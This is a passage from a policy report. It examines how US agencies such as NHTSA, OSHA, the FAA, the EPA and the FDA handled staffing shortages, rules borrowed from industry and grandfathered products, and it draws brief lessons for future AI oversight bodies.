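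By 2020 the program covered about 3,300 plants, and its inspectors were reviewing cybersecurity with guidance more than ten years old, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020). Congress let the program's legal authority expire in July 2023, so CISA, which had taken over the program and was already writing the CIRCIA rule, could no longer inspect the plants or make them report their chemicals. The specialist inspectors, a staff built up over more than a decade, no longer had a rule to enforce.

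### Early warnings that few people could read

Of the laws discussed here, the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act came closest to solving its rulemaking problem, but it had the worst trouble afterwards. In August 2000 Bridgestone/Firestone recalled millions of tires whose treads could peel off at speed, many of them on Ford Explorers. Ford had already been replacing such tires in other countries without telling NHTSA, the car safety agency. President Clinton signed the act twelve weeks after the recall, and it led NHTSA to require carmakers to report regularly on possible defects. NHTSA published the reporting rule in July 2002, within days of the date Congress had set.

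Carmakers now send NHTSA quarterly counts of complaints, warranty claims and property damage, along with every claim that a vehicle caused a death or injury. They also send "field reports", in which company staff or service shops describe a particular fault. Field reports are often the most useful because they can give an investigator a technical starting point.

By 2015, four people at NHTSA were responsible for all of this: two defects analysts, a statistician and an engineer. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, reports that staff who interpreted the statistical tests said they had no training or background in statistics. They ran the tests without working out what the results would look like if there were no defect, so they could not tell a real warning from chance. One test gave different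 answers for the same data when it should have given the same answer each time, and managers did not see that as a problem.

The data companies submitted were also poor. The rule has 24 codes for faults in vehicles that may contain more than 15,000 components, and NHTSA gave companies no detailed help in choosing among them. Some avoided the word "fire" in field reports and wrote phrases such as "strange odor" instead. NHTSA could inspect companies' records but had never done so, and the head of its defects office said it relied on the "honor system". Its staff asked companies for the documents behind their figures about 23 times a year between 2006 and 2009, but about four times a year between 2010 and 2014, as their workload grew. One carmaker left out about 1,700 death and injury claims, and NHTSA took no enforcement action until the company reported the omission itself.

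NHTSA's investigators relied more on complaints from drivers, but the agency also had too few people to read those. One employee screened every complaint first. In 2014 the agency received nearly 78,000, or about 330 each working day, and he spent half his time on other duties. That left roughly 45 seconds for each complaint. He passed about a tenth of them to eight other screeners.

In these conditions NHTSA missed a defect that killed more than a hundred people. In some General Motors (GM) cars, a light knock from the driver's knee could turn the ignition key out of the "run" position, which shut off the engine and disabled the air bags. NHTSA began receiving reports of this in 2003. That year, one driver complained that their Saturn had shut off three times after a knee touched the keys, and a contractor filed the complaint under headlight switches.

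The best clue came in 2007, when GM sent NHTSA a Wisconsin state trooper's report on a fatal crash in a 2005 Chevrolet Cobalt. The trooper thought the key had slipped and kept the air bags from opening, and had found five complaints about Cobalt ignition switches on NHTSA's website. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the report, but neither recorded the link. That November, a panel turned down a proposal to investigate air bag failures in Cobalts and Saturn Ions, based on a mistaken idea of when the air bags were supposed to open. The employee assigned to monitor the problem left in 2008, and nobody took over.

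In 2012 GM began submitting field reports in a newer Microsoft Word format that NHTSA's software could not read. Of 13 reports on the Cobalt's air bags that may have involved the ignition switch, staff looked at one before the recall. They did not notice the format problem until afterwards.

GM began the recall in February 2014, and it eventually covered 8.7 million vehicles in the United States. The defect caused at least 124 deaths, according to The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations*.

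More staff might not have been enough to prevent this. GM admitted in a 2015 settlement with federal prosecutors that it had hidden the defect from NHTSA, and the inspector general did not examine whether GM had told NHTSA everything. NHTSA's managers also disagreed about how much evidence should trigger an investigation, and preferred cases likely to end in a recall. But the trooper's report was in NHTSA's files, and a reader who understood air bags could have seen what it meant. Three screeners assigned to air bags had no training in them. One, hired to review child seats, had no engineering or automotive background.

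The carmakers' data was worth only as much as the NHTSA staff who read it, because its whole purpose was to let the agency spot a pattern before people died. That is the lesson usually drawn from the case, but it applies a little less well to chemical plants. More than 3,000 of them cut or changed their stocks so that they no longer counted as high-risk, at a time when DHS was approving few plans or none. Having to report led them to act because they could leave the program by keeping less of a dangerous substance. Carmakers that report a fault have no such way out, and neither do companies that report a cyber incident under CIRCIA, so that law will also depend heavily on who reads the reports.

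NHTSA accepted all 17 of the inspector general's recommendations, and the Obama administration had been asking Congress for $31.3 million for the defects office, about three times its budget, according to Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine. But the DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) found that NHTSA had still not carried out the training plan it wrote in response to a 2011 audit.

### What each hiring lever achieved

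Congress and agencies have several ways to get staff faster. *Direct-hire authority* lets an agency recruit without the normal federal competitive hiring steps. TSA had broader authority, because the 2001 act let its head hire screeners and set their pay outside the ordinary civil-service rules. Without it, TSA would probably have missed the deadlines, because ordinary federal hiring is so slow. But this authority did not speed up vetting. According to the 2004 audit, the standard time was 75 days for a routine federal background check and 120 days for the fuller investigation that the most sensitive jobs required. An agency recruiting a few experts for sensitive work could choose them in a week and still wait four months for them to start.

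Higher pay also seems to have helped TSA hire airport screeners. Private screeners had often earned little more than the minimum wage, and many left within a year. TSA paid more and received about 30 applications for every job. But the economy was weak in 2002 and many people wanted to help after the attacks, so pay may not fully explain the response. Neither NHTSA nor the chemical program is a good test of whether higher pay attracts scarce experts. The CHIPS program for semiconductor factories, which recruited specialists after 2022, is a better one. NHTSA could have taken the cheaper step of helping its screeners keep up their professional certificates, such as those for car mechanics. Screeners who wanted to do so had to study in their own time and generally at their own expense.

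Borrowed staff can arrive sooner than anyone else. TSA's 12 employees relied on executives lent by other agencies and private companies, and one of the company executives took charge of all hiring in June 2002. These executives knew how to run large projects, but many had little or no experience of federal purchasing, and TSA lost control of its costs on the contract. It might have done better if it had also borrowed contracting officers from an established agency. Borrowed staff also return to their own employers, which matters more for a program that has to judge security plans for decades than for a hiring drive that lasts a year.

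Contractors helped most with volume, since TSA could not have tested 328,000 people itself. But TSA still needed government staff to define the job, check the work and control the cost, and it did not have enough of them. Its contracting office grew from 13 people in June 2002 to 73 by January 2005. In the chemical program, the 2011 memo listed too much reliance on contractors as a problem, yet the process that worked from 2012 also used them. By then reviewers had a clearer idea of what a good plan looked like, and government employees decided each case. At NHTSA, the contractors who entered drivers' complaints into the database misfiled some about the ignition switch.

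The best evidence on scarce experts in these cases concerns staff an agency already employed. The chemical office became several times faster between 2012 and 2015, after it changed how its reviewers worked and they gained experience. That improvement took years, and the office had approved nothing in the five years before it. To meet a deadline 12 or 24 months after its law passes, an agency would have to recruit its first experts, and teach them how to judge a plan or read a field report, before the law passed.

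## What happens when the agency takes its rules from industry?

An agency that must write rules before it has hired its experts can draw on the companies it regulates. They usually know far more about their products than the agency's staff do. They hold the data on production and accidents and have worked out how to test the products. Their engineers have often already written standards through a trade association or technical society. The agency can copy such a standard in days, while hiring someone able to write one takes months.

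Agencies borrow from industry in several ways. Trade associations may draft rules for the agency to approve, as happened across American industry in 1933. The agency may adopt a *consensus standard*, a technical standard that a private body writes, usually with industry taking part. It can copy the standard's text or cite it, and citing it is called incorporation by reference. Company employees may also check their employer's products on the agency's behalf, as Boeing's engineers do for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

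Relying on industry saves the agency work at first but can make it less able to do that work later. The number in a standard comes from a long argument about evidence, cost and what equipment can achieve. An agency that copies the number misses that argument, so ten years later its staff may not know whether the number is still right or how to defend a better one. Engineers who read summaries of other people's tests also get less practice at spotting a bad test. The agency then needs industry's help with the next decision too. This dependence can develop even when everyone involved is honest. It differs from *regulatory capture*, in which an agency comes to put the industry's interests ahead of the public's, though an agency that depends on industry for its facts is easier to capture.

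### Factories and farms in 1933

In 1933, with the Depression near its worst, Congress passed two laws to raise prices and incomes. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Agricultural Adjustment Act on May 12 and the National Industrial Recovery Act on June 16. Both set broad goals and left the executive branch to work out how to reach them. Skocpol and Finegold (1982), in *State Capacity and Economic Intervention in the Early New Deal*, compared the outcomes of the two laws.

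The industrial law called for a "code of fair competition" in each industry that would control how companies competed, set minimum wages and maximum hours, and guarantee workers' right to organize. Roosevelt gave the job to a new agency, the National Recovery Administration (NRA), under General Hugh Johnson, who had served on the board that mobilized industry in the First World War. Johnson started with no staff and eventually had more than 3,000. The NRA had approved codes for the major industries by October and went on to approve more than 500, covering about 96 percent of US industry. None of the agencies in the previous sections wrote rules nearly as fast.

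The NRA was able to produce its codes because industry did most of the writing. The government knew little more about how industries worked than it had during World War I, and it had no officials with experience regulating them. The NRA's deputy administrators came almost entirely from business, in some cases from the industry whose code they were negotiating. Trade associations supplied most of the people for the "code authorities" that applied each code. Workers had representatives on fewer than 10 percent of the first code authorities, and consumers on about 2 percent. The codes' labor provisions tended to have loopholes, and most industries got production cuts and higher prices.

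Business leaders got nearly everything they asked for, but within two years many were sick of it. Almost any group of companies could call itself an industry, so one business might fall under several codes, pay a separate fee for each, and face conflicting orders. Large companies fought small ones, and chain stores fought independent shops. Nobody at the NRA had enough knowledge or authority to settle these disputes.

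The cotton textile industry's association wrote the first approved code, but the industry's code authority could cut production only after overproduction had hurt most manufacturers. By the summer of 1934 the association's officials saw that they needed someone to watch the statistics and act sooner. But that person might be a government expert, which the manufacturers were determined to avoid. When the NRA did acquire its own experts, some spoke up for workers and consumers, and companies grew even more hostile.

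The Supreme Court ended the codes in May 1935, in a case about poultry dealers in Brooklyn. The Court noted that the law let the president approve a code when a trade association applied for one, and held that Congress had given away too much of its power to make law. Congress did not revive the program.

A dispute between its leaders handicapped the farm program from the start. Roosevelt put George Peek in charge of the new Agricultural Adjustment Administration (AAA). Peek wanted to fix prices and sell surpluses abroad, but his superior, Agriculture Secretary Henry Wallace, wanted to pay farmers to grow less. Peek insisted on separate offices that duplicated Wallace's, and the two camps fought for most of 1933 until Peek lost and left. His successor merged the offices and settled on paying farmers to cut production.

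Unlike the NRA, the AAA sat inside an established department that had been studying its subject for decades. The AAA needed the crop and livestock records that the Agriculture Department's economists had kept for years to work out how much a farmer normally grew, and so how much to pay him for growing less. The department's Extension Service, which already advised farmers around the country, organized the local committees that ran the program. Economists from the department and the state agricultural colleges took the key posts. One of them, Milburn Wilson, had his solution ready in advance, like the successful advocates described earlier. He had been promoting production controls before Roosevelt took office, but had failed to persuade Congress or the farm groups.

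Between 1933 and 1936, farm prices rose relative to industrial prices, which was the program's aim. When the Supreme Court struck down the farm law in 1936, the department's planners had a replacement ready, and Congress passed it the same year.

The two agencies make an unusually close comparison because the same Congress created both within weeks, but they differed in more than expertise. One objection is that farming was easier to control, since farmers decide what to plant once a year while factories adjust output all the time. Skocpol and Finegold answer that many industries had only a few large companies to coordinate, while the AAA had to deal with millions of farms. Their point about numbers is fair, but it leaves out that the AAA paid farmers to cooperate, and the NRA had no comparable payments to offer. The farm law also had one main aim, higher prices, while the NRA was supposed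 to raise profits and wages at the same time. Expert staff would not have removed the conflict between those two aims.

Political strength may also explain part of the difference. The sociologist G. William Domhoff, a critic of Skocpol's work on the New Deal, faults her for neglecting earlier research on power. A reader who shares his view would ask whether landowners did more than economists to keep the farm program alive. Skocpol and Finegold's own account gives some evidence that they did. The main farm lobby grew alongside the AAA's local committees and then defended the program, and commercial farmers used it to hold off challenges from the rural poor. So an agency with its own experts can still serve the better-off part of the industry it regulates.

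Skocpol and Finegold also measure success by whether a program met its administrative goals and survived. Neither program they compare seems to have done much for national recovery. The comparison is still good evidence for the narrower point that the NRA failed industry as well as the public. Companies that write their own rules need an outside referee between them, and an agency without experts cannot be one. The self-regulatory body that some people have proposed for AI companies would need a referee too.

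### Car safety standards in 144 days

In the 1966 car safety law, Congress required a new agency to base its first federal standards on existing ones, such as those of the Society of Automotive Engineers, a professional body for people who design vehicles, according to the encyclopedia article *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966*. President Lyndon Johnson signed the act on September 9, and the standards were due by January 31, 1967, which gave the agency 144 days. The agency, which later became NHTSA, also published a notice asking for suggestions, according to a letter NHTSA wrote a few years afterwards.

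The agency met the deadline, issuing about 20 standards for parts such as seat belts, brakes, windshields and steering columns. Most applied to cars built from January 1968. None of the rules in GAO's sample was finished as quickly.

Standards based on existing ones could do little more than make every carmaker match what the better carmakers already did. That still helped people who bought cars from the others. Congress seems to have expected the first standards to be modest, because it gave the agency until January 31, 1968, to issue new and revised standards, which did not have to come from existing ones.

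NHTSA has been much slower to issue rules it had to develop itself, as its backlog suggests. But the contrast exaggerates the benefit of borrowing industry standards, because agencies in 1967 did not have to send their rules through White House review or prepare most of the analyses that now accompany them. Even original standards would have moved faster then.

### OSHA's 4,000 borrowed standards

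Congress used the same method on a larger scale in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. The act gave the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) two years to adopt national consensus standards and existing federal standards on workplace safety without following the usual rulemaking procedure. The act, as reproduced in OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards*, required the agency to adopt all of them except any that would not improve safety or health.

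OSHA officially justified taking rules from industry on the grounds that industry already knew the standards and the people they affected had already had a chance to comment on them. This argument is in the regulation that opens OSHA's rulebook, reprinted by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller. In its first year OSHA adopted more than 4,000 general industry standards, plus others for particular industries such as construction.

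Many of the standards OSHA took from industry turned out to be trivial or irrelevant to safety, and employers ridiculed them. A private standards body writes for companies that choose to follow its advice, so it loses little by including minor points. Those points cause much more resentment when an inspector can fine people for ignoring them. In 1978, seven years after adopting the standards, OSHA revoked more than 900 of them. Some of the revoked provisions concerned laundry machinery, bakery equipment and cooperage (barrel-making), according to the abstract of the rule (OSHA, 1978). According to a later notice (OSHA, 1996), people had called them "nuisance standards".

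Copying private standards also caused a legal problem that probably left some workers worse off than if OSHA had adopted nothing. These standards often say that a company "should" do something, and in 1980 the commission that hears appeals against OSHA's citations issued a decision that left the agency unable to enforce such wording. OSHA can normally fall back on the general duty clause, which requires employers to protect workers from serious hazards that no specific standard covers. But it could not use the clause where one of these advisory provisions applied. OSHA (1984) explained that this left a gap in protection, and that revoking the provisions would let it cite employers for the most serious hazards again.

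Editing the borrowed text was also risky. OSHA adopted a private standard on woodworking machinery but left out an introductory note about saw guards. In a case before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), a judge concluded that OSHA had no power to omit the note, because the 1970 act allowed it to adopt a standard but not to amend one.

### Limits from 1968

The most lasting part of the 1971 package was a list of permissible exposure limits, which cap how much of a chemical workplace air may contain. About 400 of the limits came from a 1968 list by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private association of workplace health specialists. The Labor Department had already applied that list to government contractors, so it counted as an existing federal standard. About 25 more came from a private standards body.

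OSHA now calls many of its limits "outdated and inadequate" and recommends that employers consider using stricter ones from California, a federal research institute or ACGIH. Many large companies have written their own. The old limits mostly protect against immediate effects, such as irritation or poisoning, and take little account of research on diseases that develop over years of exposure to small amounts.

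OSHA has tried to replace them. Its notice *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014) gives the history, which the table summarizes.

| How OSHA set or tried to set limits | Chemicals | Analysis behind them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption of existing limits, 1971 | About 425 | None required | Most still in force |
| Single update, 1989 | 212 stricter limits and 164 new ones | More than 2,000 studies and a survey of 5,700 companies | Court threw out the whole rule in 1992 |
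| Smaller update, from 1995 | 60, cut to 20 and then to 7 | Several years of detailed work on each | OSHA dropped the project |
| Separate rules since 1971 | About 30 | Full study of each chemical | Most in force |

The 1989 rule had wide support from industry and labor. OSHA estimated that more than 4.5 million workers were breathing air above the new limits and that the rule would prevent 683 deaths a year. Some companies sued because they thought OSHA had dealt with too many chemicals at once, and some unions sued because they wanted stricter limits. Together they challenged only 23 of the 428 limits, but the federal appeals court in Atlanta threw out all 428.

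The court was applying a test from the Supreme Court's 1980 decision on benzene, a chemical that causes leukemia. Before lowering a limit, OSHA must show that the existing one leaves workers facing a significant risk. The appeals judges held that OSHA had not shown this for each chemical, explained how it chose each new limit, or shown that every affected industry could comply. OSHA had never had to show any of this for the 1971 limits, but because they were now law, it had to prove each one inadequate before changing it.

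The failure in 1989 was therefore only partly about expertise. OSHA had done a great deal of work, and another court might have been more lenient. But the agency had again used the hygienists' list, this time the 1987–88 edition, to decide which chemicals to cover. It set the limits largely by judgment and had trouble justifying those judgments chemical by chemical. OSHA writes that the analysis it has felt obliged to do since then has used up so many resources that it struggles to put the most dangerous substances first.

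The delay may have caused fewer deaths than the 1989 estimate implies. When OSHA studied seven chemicals in detail in the 1990s, it found that workers' exposure to some of them had fallen substantially anyway. Even so, David Michaels said while he was head of OSHA that many of the limits were "dangerously out of date", according to the workplace safety magazine ISHN.

### Boeing staff who work for the FAA

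Unlike the other agencies discussed here, the FAA had plenty of experts when it began to rely on industry. Federal law lets it appoint company employees to carry out some of its checks. Since 2005, its Organization Designation Authorization program has let it authorize whole companies to choose and manage these employees. Boeing joined in 2009, and by 2015 about 80 organizations took part, according to the Department of Transportation OIG (2015). The inspector general had warned in 2011 that the FAA needed to monitor these employees better and train its own engineers to oversee them. A joint government and industry report in 2012 recommended expanding the program.

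The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 people, 25 of them engineers and technical project managers (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight*). About 1,500 Boeing employees did work on the FAA's behalf, or about 60 for each engineer or technical project manager in the office. Boeing set those employees' pay and controlled their careers.

In March 2017 the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX, an updated version of a plane it had first approved 50 years earlier. The new model included flight control software, known as MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down automatically based on readings from a single sensor. After the software responded to false readings, a Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa the following March, killing 346 people in total.

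The Department of Transportation OIG found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established approval process. But the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS and did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash. The Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf were not independent enough, and the FAA's own engineers struggled to find time both to approve designs and to oversee Boeing's staff.

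*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed regulatory capture. According to Business Jet Traveler, the House investigators documented several cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA did not pass on information that could have made the plane safer. In one case, an employee raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not tell the FAA.

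Delegation is not the only possible explanation. The House staff also found that Boeing had in several cases tried to keep important information from regulators, and a larger FAA office could have been misled too. Because the MAX was officially an update, the FAA concentrated on what had changed and did not review the whole plane. After the crashes, a committee set up by the Transportation Department asked a range of experts whether a full review would have made the plane safer, and they all said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the plane later told the Senate that they were wrong, because an update did not have to meet many of the newer safety rules.

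It is also hard to prove that delegation weakened the FAA's expertise. The audits show that the agency's engineers lacked time, training and a full picture of the software, but the agency might have been short of engineers under any system. Still, these gaps are what one would expect if delegation had weakened its expertise, because an engineer who spends the day supervising other people's approvals has less time to study a new system in depth. The FAA misread one system on a plane it had known for half a century, so long experience with a product does not guarantee that an agency will understand a new part of it.

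Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act strengthened staffing in the FAA division that oversees Boeing, according to airfreight.news, and allowed larger penalties for companies that pressure employees who act for the FAA. It also required an independent panel to examine how Boeing managed these employees. The panel's report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, which the FAA published in February 2024, drew on more than 250 interviews. It found that Boeing had reorganized the employees' unit in a way that reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still punish employees through their pay or the order of furloughs.

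The problem extends beyond Boeing. A witness told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had tested General Electric engines on the FAA's behalf while he was also responsible for getting them ready to pass. This kind of conflict could affect independent verification organizations, the private bodies that some proposals would license to assess how AI developers handle risk.

The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone. By then there had been another accident. In January 2024, a section of fuselage called a door plug blew out of a two-month-old 737 MAX shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The Department of Transportation OIG (2024) concluded that the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production was not effective. This finding is weaker evidence about delegated design approval, because it concerned factory work. But the accident happened three years after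 the reform law, which suggests that rebuilding an agency's ability to supervise a company takes longer than passing a law to require it.

### Was borrowing better than waiting?

Agencies that borrowed existing rules were much faster than agencies that wrote their own. The NRA had codes for the major industries in about four months, the car agency met a deadline of less than five months, and OSHA adopted its first standards within a year. OSHA has since set or updated limits for only about 30 chemicals through its ordinary procedure. If it had refused to copy anything in 1971, most of the roughly 470 substances it now regulates would probably have no federal limit. Many of the limits are too weak, but even a weak limit lets an inspector act against the worst employers.

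The defense of delegation is similar. Fox Business' *FAA delegated portions of Boeing's Max Jet review to company* reported that Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, told a House panel after the second MAX crash that the delegation program was not self-certification. He said it let the FAA use industry's expertise while holding the company responsible for complying. The inspector general has also described the FAA's overall safety record as excellent, and that record covers decades in which company employees did some of the agency's work. To replace them, the FAA would need an enormous number of engineers and would have to hire many of them from the companies it regulates.

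These are good arguments for borrowing, but they hold only if the agency can tell a good standard from a bad one and change it when the evidence changes. The AAA relied on farmers too, through the local committees that ran its program, but government economists wrote the plan and held the figures. The NRA could not judge the codes it approved. In 1971 OSHA had neither the time nor much legal freedom to sort the useful standards from the trivial ones.

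Congress could have made OSHA's borrowed limits easier to replace. It expected OSHA to improve them constantly, but the agency's power to adopt standards quickly lasted only two years, so it could not adopt ACGIH's later lists the same way. Tying the federal limits to the list automatically would have kept them current, but it would also have let a private association write federal law without public comment. ACGIH does not want that role. It considers only health when it sets its values, and it thinks governments should also weigh cost and whether employers can comply before turning them into law.

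A more reasonable compromise would have been to set a date for reviewing each borrowed limit and provide the staff to do it, but OSHA would also have needed a legal test that it could meet for hundreds of chemicals.

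## What can no longer be undone by the time the agency is ready?

OSHA's old exposure limits were hard to replace because they had become law. Other early arrangements become hard to change even if nobody writes them into law. While a new agency hires staff and drafts rules, companies keep selling their products, customers come to depend on them, and states spend the money Congress has sent. An agency that is ready five years later may have to take away something people already use, which is much harder than keeping it off the market.

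One reason is that the burden of proof can shift once a product goes on sale. Before then, a law can make the company show that the product is safe. Afterwards, the agency usually has to show that it is dangerous, and it often needs the company's own data. Closing a working factory also causes much larger losses than forbidding one that nobody has built, because the owner loses the investment and the staff lose their jobs. An agency that must weigh costs against benefits has to count those losses, and the owner has a strong reason to sue.

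Congress often avoids this fight by *grandfathering*, which means letting products already on the market stay there without meeting the new law's test. Congress can have good reasons for this, including that no agency can review everything at once. In 1976 nobody could have halted the sale of every industrial chemical while the government tested them all, and patients with pacemakers needed replacements. But grandfathering favors old products over new ones, which must pass the test. If the exemption lasts until the agency acts, a slow agency can make it nearly permanent.

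### 62,000 chemicals and one ban

The Toxic Substances Control Act of October 1976 gave the EPA power to order tests on industrial chemicals and to restrict dangerous ones. It was only partly a response to a crisis. Congress had been considering such bills since 1971, though news in 1975 that a Virginia plant had poisoned its workers with the pesticide Kepone helped get one passed.

About 62,000 chemicals were on the market when the EPA compiled its first inventory, and the Toxic Substances Control Act let companies go on making them without a review. Companies had to notify the EPA 90 days before making a new chemical, but they could go ahead unless the EPA found an unreasonable risk and acted on it in that time. New chemicals were therefore allowed by default when the agency was too overworked to act.

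The EPA could still restrict an old chemical, but it had to show that the risk was unreasonable and choose the least burdensome way to control it. It tried with asbestos, a fiber used in insulation, pipes and brakes that causes cancer when inhaled. In 1989, after ten years of work, the agency banned almost all products containing asbestos, in stages. Manufacturers sued, and in October 1991 a federal appeals court in New Orleans threw out most of the ban. The judges held that the EPA had not properly considered milder measures, and they thought some of the costs were out of proportion to the lives saved. The ban survived mainly for new uses. In the act's first 40 years, the EPA used this power on only five existing chemicals or chemical families.

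A shortage of staff explains little of that record. The EPA had spent a decade on asbestos, which was about as good a target as it could have chosen. Congress had exempted the old chemicals and required the EPA to meet a demanding legal test for each one it wanted to restrict.

Congress rewrote the act in 2016. The EPA no longer has to choose the least burdensome measure, and it must ignore cost when judging whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable. It must also review the old chemicals, with a deadline for each step. Companies can no longer start producing a new chemical before the EPA has made a decision. The table gives the agency's record on the first ten old chemicals, including asbestos, according to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023).

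| Step | Time allowed | Record by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the scope of the evaluation | 6 months | All ten on time |
| Finish the evaluation | 3 years, plus a possible 6 months | One on time, nine between 2 and 7 months late |
| Propose a rule | 1 year after the evaluation | One proposed, 4 months late |
| Finish the rule | 2 years after the evaluation | None |

Evaluations that run a few months late are a small delay compared with those at NHTSA or the CFTC. The EPA did much worse on new chemicals. In each year from 2017 to 2021, between 3 and 14 percent of the reviews it completed had taken 90 days or less. The EPA does not count the others as late, because the companies had almost always agreed to pause the review period.

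EPA officials mainly blamed a shortage of people. The office responsible had about 300 full-time-equivalent staff in July 2018 and 305 in fiscal year 2022, when it estimated that it needed 374. In June 2022 the division that reviews new chemicals had two specialists in human health risk and planned to have about 11. Freedhoff (2024), who ran the EPA's chemical safety office, told the Senate that the agency's inspector general had found in 2021 that the EPA would need 140 percent more capacity to meet the deadlines for the 24 evaluations then under way. The EPA's own figures imply a gap of only 23 percent, probably because they cover the whole office and the inspector general looked only at the evaluations.

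Congress had given the EPA much more work but little more money. In Chemical Processing's *Inspector General Report Exposes EPA's Resource Shortfall in TSCA Review Process*, the agency blamed the first Trump administration, which it said had never asked for an increase. GAO's figures largely support that claim. The EPA requested between $59 million and $69 million a year for the program for fiscal years 2018 to 2021, compared with $67 million for 2017. It requested $124 million for 2023.

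Besides its difficulties with money, the EPA faced court challenges to three of the four rules that set out how it would run the program, GAO reported in 2019. One case forced it to evaluate asbestos already in buildings as well as asbestos still in trade. In 2021 the agency reopened evaluations it had already finished, partly because it had assumed that workers always wore protective equipment. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) recommends a more systematic process for managing reviews of new chemicals. *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays* (Borst, 2025) reports that GAO sided with chemical manufacturers on the root cause of the delays.

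Slow reviews of new chemicals also protect old ones from competition. Industry representatives told GAO that new chemicals are typically safer than those they replace, so delay prolongs people's exposure to the older ones. They have an interest in saying so, and an environmental group replied that the reviews are meant to be thorough and that GAO should not judge them by speed. But the industry's argument follows from how the law works, because a company can sell an old chemical for years before the EPA reviews it, while its competitor waits for permission to sell a substitute.

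The EPA must keep at least 20 old chemicals under evaluation. If it evaluated 20 at a time and finished each in three years, it would cover fewer than 700 in a century. In February 2022 its inventory listed 86,631 chemicals, 42,039 of them in active use. Many are probably harmless, but the EPA has not evaluated most of them.

In March 2024, almost 35 years after its first attempt to ban asbestos, the EPA banned chrysotile, the only kind that companies still imported. Some chlorine manufacturers still relied on asbestos in their plants, and the agency gave them up to 12 years to finish converting.

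### High-risk devices on a temporary exemption

Until 1976 a company could sell most medical devices in the United States without first showing the government that they were safe. The law changed after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that doctors placed in the womb, caused infections that left some women infertile and killed others. The device went on sale in 1971, and its maker stopped selling it in the United States in 1974. Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments in May 1976 and gave the job of carrying them out to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had long reviewed new drugs but generally not new devices.

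The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class III, the riskiest, includes pacemakers and replacement heart valves. Congress intended these devices to need *premarket approval*, which requires the maker to show, usually with clinical data, that the device is safe and works. Devices in the lower classes mostly take a lighter route called 510(k), after a section of the food and drug law. The maker has to show only that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market.

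Congress let class III devices that were on sale before May 28, 1976, and later devices equivalent to them, take a lighter route than premarket approval. Each type could stay on that route until the FDA issued a regulation either requiring premarket approval or moving the type to a lower class. FDA's *515 Program Initiative* reports that more than 170 types began this way and describes the arrangement as temporary, but the 1976 law set no date for ending it.

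By the late 1980s the FDA had still not acted on many of the device types. In 1990 Congress ordered it to decide by December 1995 which of them belonged in class III, and then draw up a schedule for requiring approval. The FDA published a strategy in 1994 with no completion dates. It covered 117 types, 15 of which the FDA considered an unreasonably high risk to public health.

GAO's *Medical Devices* (2009), an audit ordered by Congress, found the exemption still in use. In fiscal years 2003 to 2007 the FDA received 342 class III submissions by the lighter route and cleared 228 of them, covering 24 types of device. Two-thirds of the 228 were for devices that were implantable, sustained life or posed a significant risk, compared with a quarter of the class II devices cleared the same way. Thirty-nine were for types that the FDA had put in its unreasonably high risk group in 1994. The comparisons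 were also far removed from the original products, because a maker can claim equivalence to a device that the FDA cleared as equivalent to another. A 2008 submission might rest on the 20th version of something sold before 1976.

FDA reviewers looked harder at class III devices than at those in the lower classes. A third of the class III submissions failed or dropped out, compared with a tenth of the others.

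One of the exempt types was an artificial hip in which both the ball and the socket are metal. DePuy Orthopaedics (2005) told the FDA that its ASR hip cup was equivalent to three older products, two of them its own, and the FDA cleared it. In July 2008 the agency cleared a related version, the ASR XL. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2018) points out that many of the older devices in such chains of equivalence had never been assessed for safety and effectiveness. DePuy began a recall in August 2010, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall* notice (2011). Premarket approval would normally have required the company to test the hip in patients before selling it widely. That might not have prevented the recall, because a hip can take years to fail and a trial may not run that long.

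In 2009, soon after the audit, the FDA asked manufacturers for data on the remaining 26 types. It aimed to finish by mid-2015 but took until December 2019, according to a later GAO note on its recommendation. That was 43 years after the exemption began and 24 years after the 1995 deadline that Congress had set in 1990.

Congress tried to help in 2012 by letting the FDA settle each type with an administrative order, which takes fewer steps than a regulation. According to FDA's *515 Project Status*, the agency settled seven types in 2011 and 2012 under the old procedure and 19 over the next seven years under the new one, so the change did not obviously speed it up. But Congress had also required an expert panel to meet on each type, and the FDA may have left the harder cases until last.

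The FDA kept ten of the 26 types in class III, including the metal hips in 2016. It moved another ten to a lower class and divided the other six by use or technology. The lighter route had been about right for the ten it moved down, and requiring full approval for them in 1976 would have cost the companies and the agency a lot for little gain.

Congress chose to create the exemption without an end date. The FDA was responsible for the delay after 1990, because by then the law did set dates. The agency told GAO that it would act as resources and priorities allowed. Limited resources are a plausible explanation. In fiscal year 2005 the FDA spent about $18,200 on the average 510(k) review and $870,000 on the average premarket approval, so every type of device it moved to the stricter route added to its workload. But GAO did not report how many people were working on the exempt devices, and the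 FDA started on the last 26 within months of a critical audit, so low priority may have mattered as much as lack of capacity.

### Voting machines before voting standards

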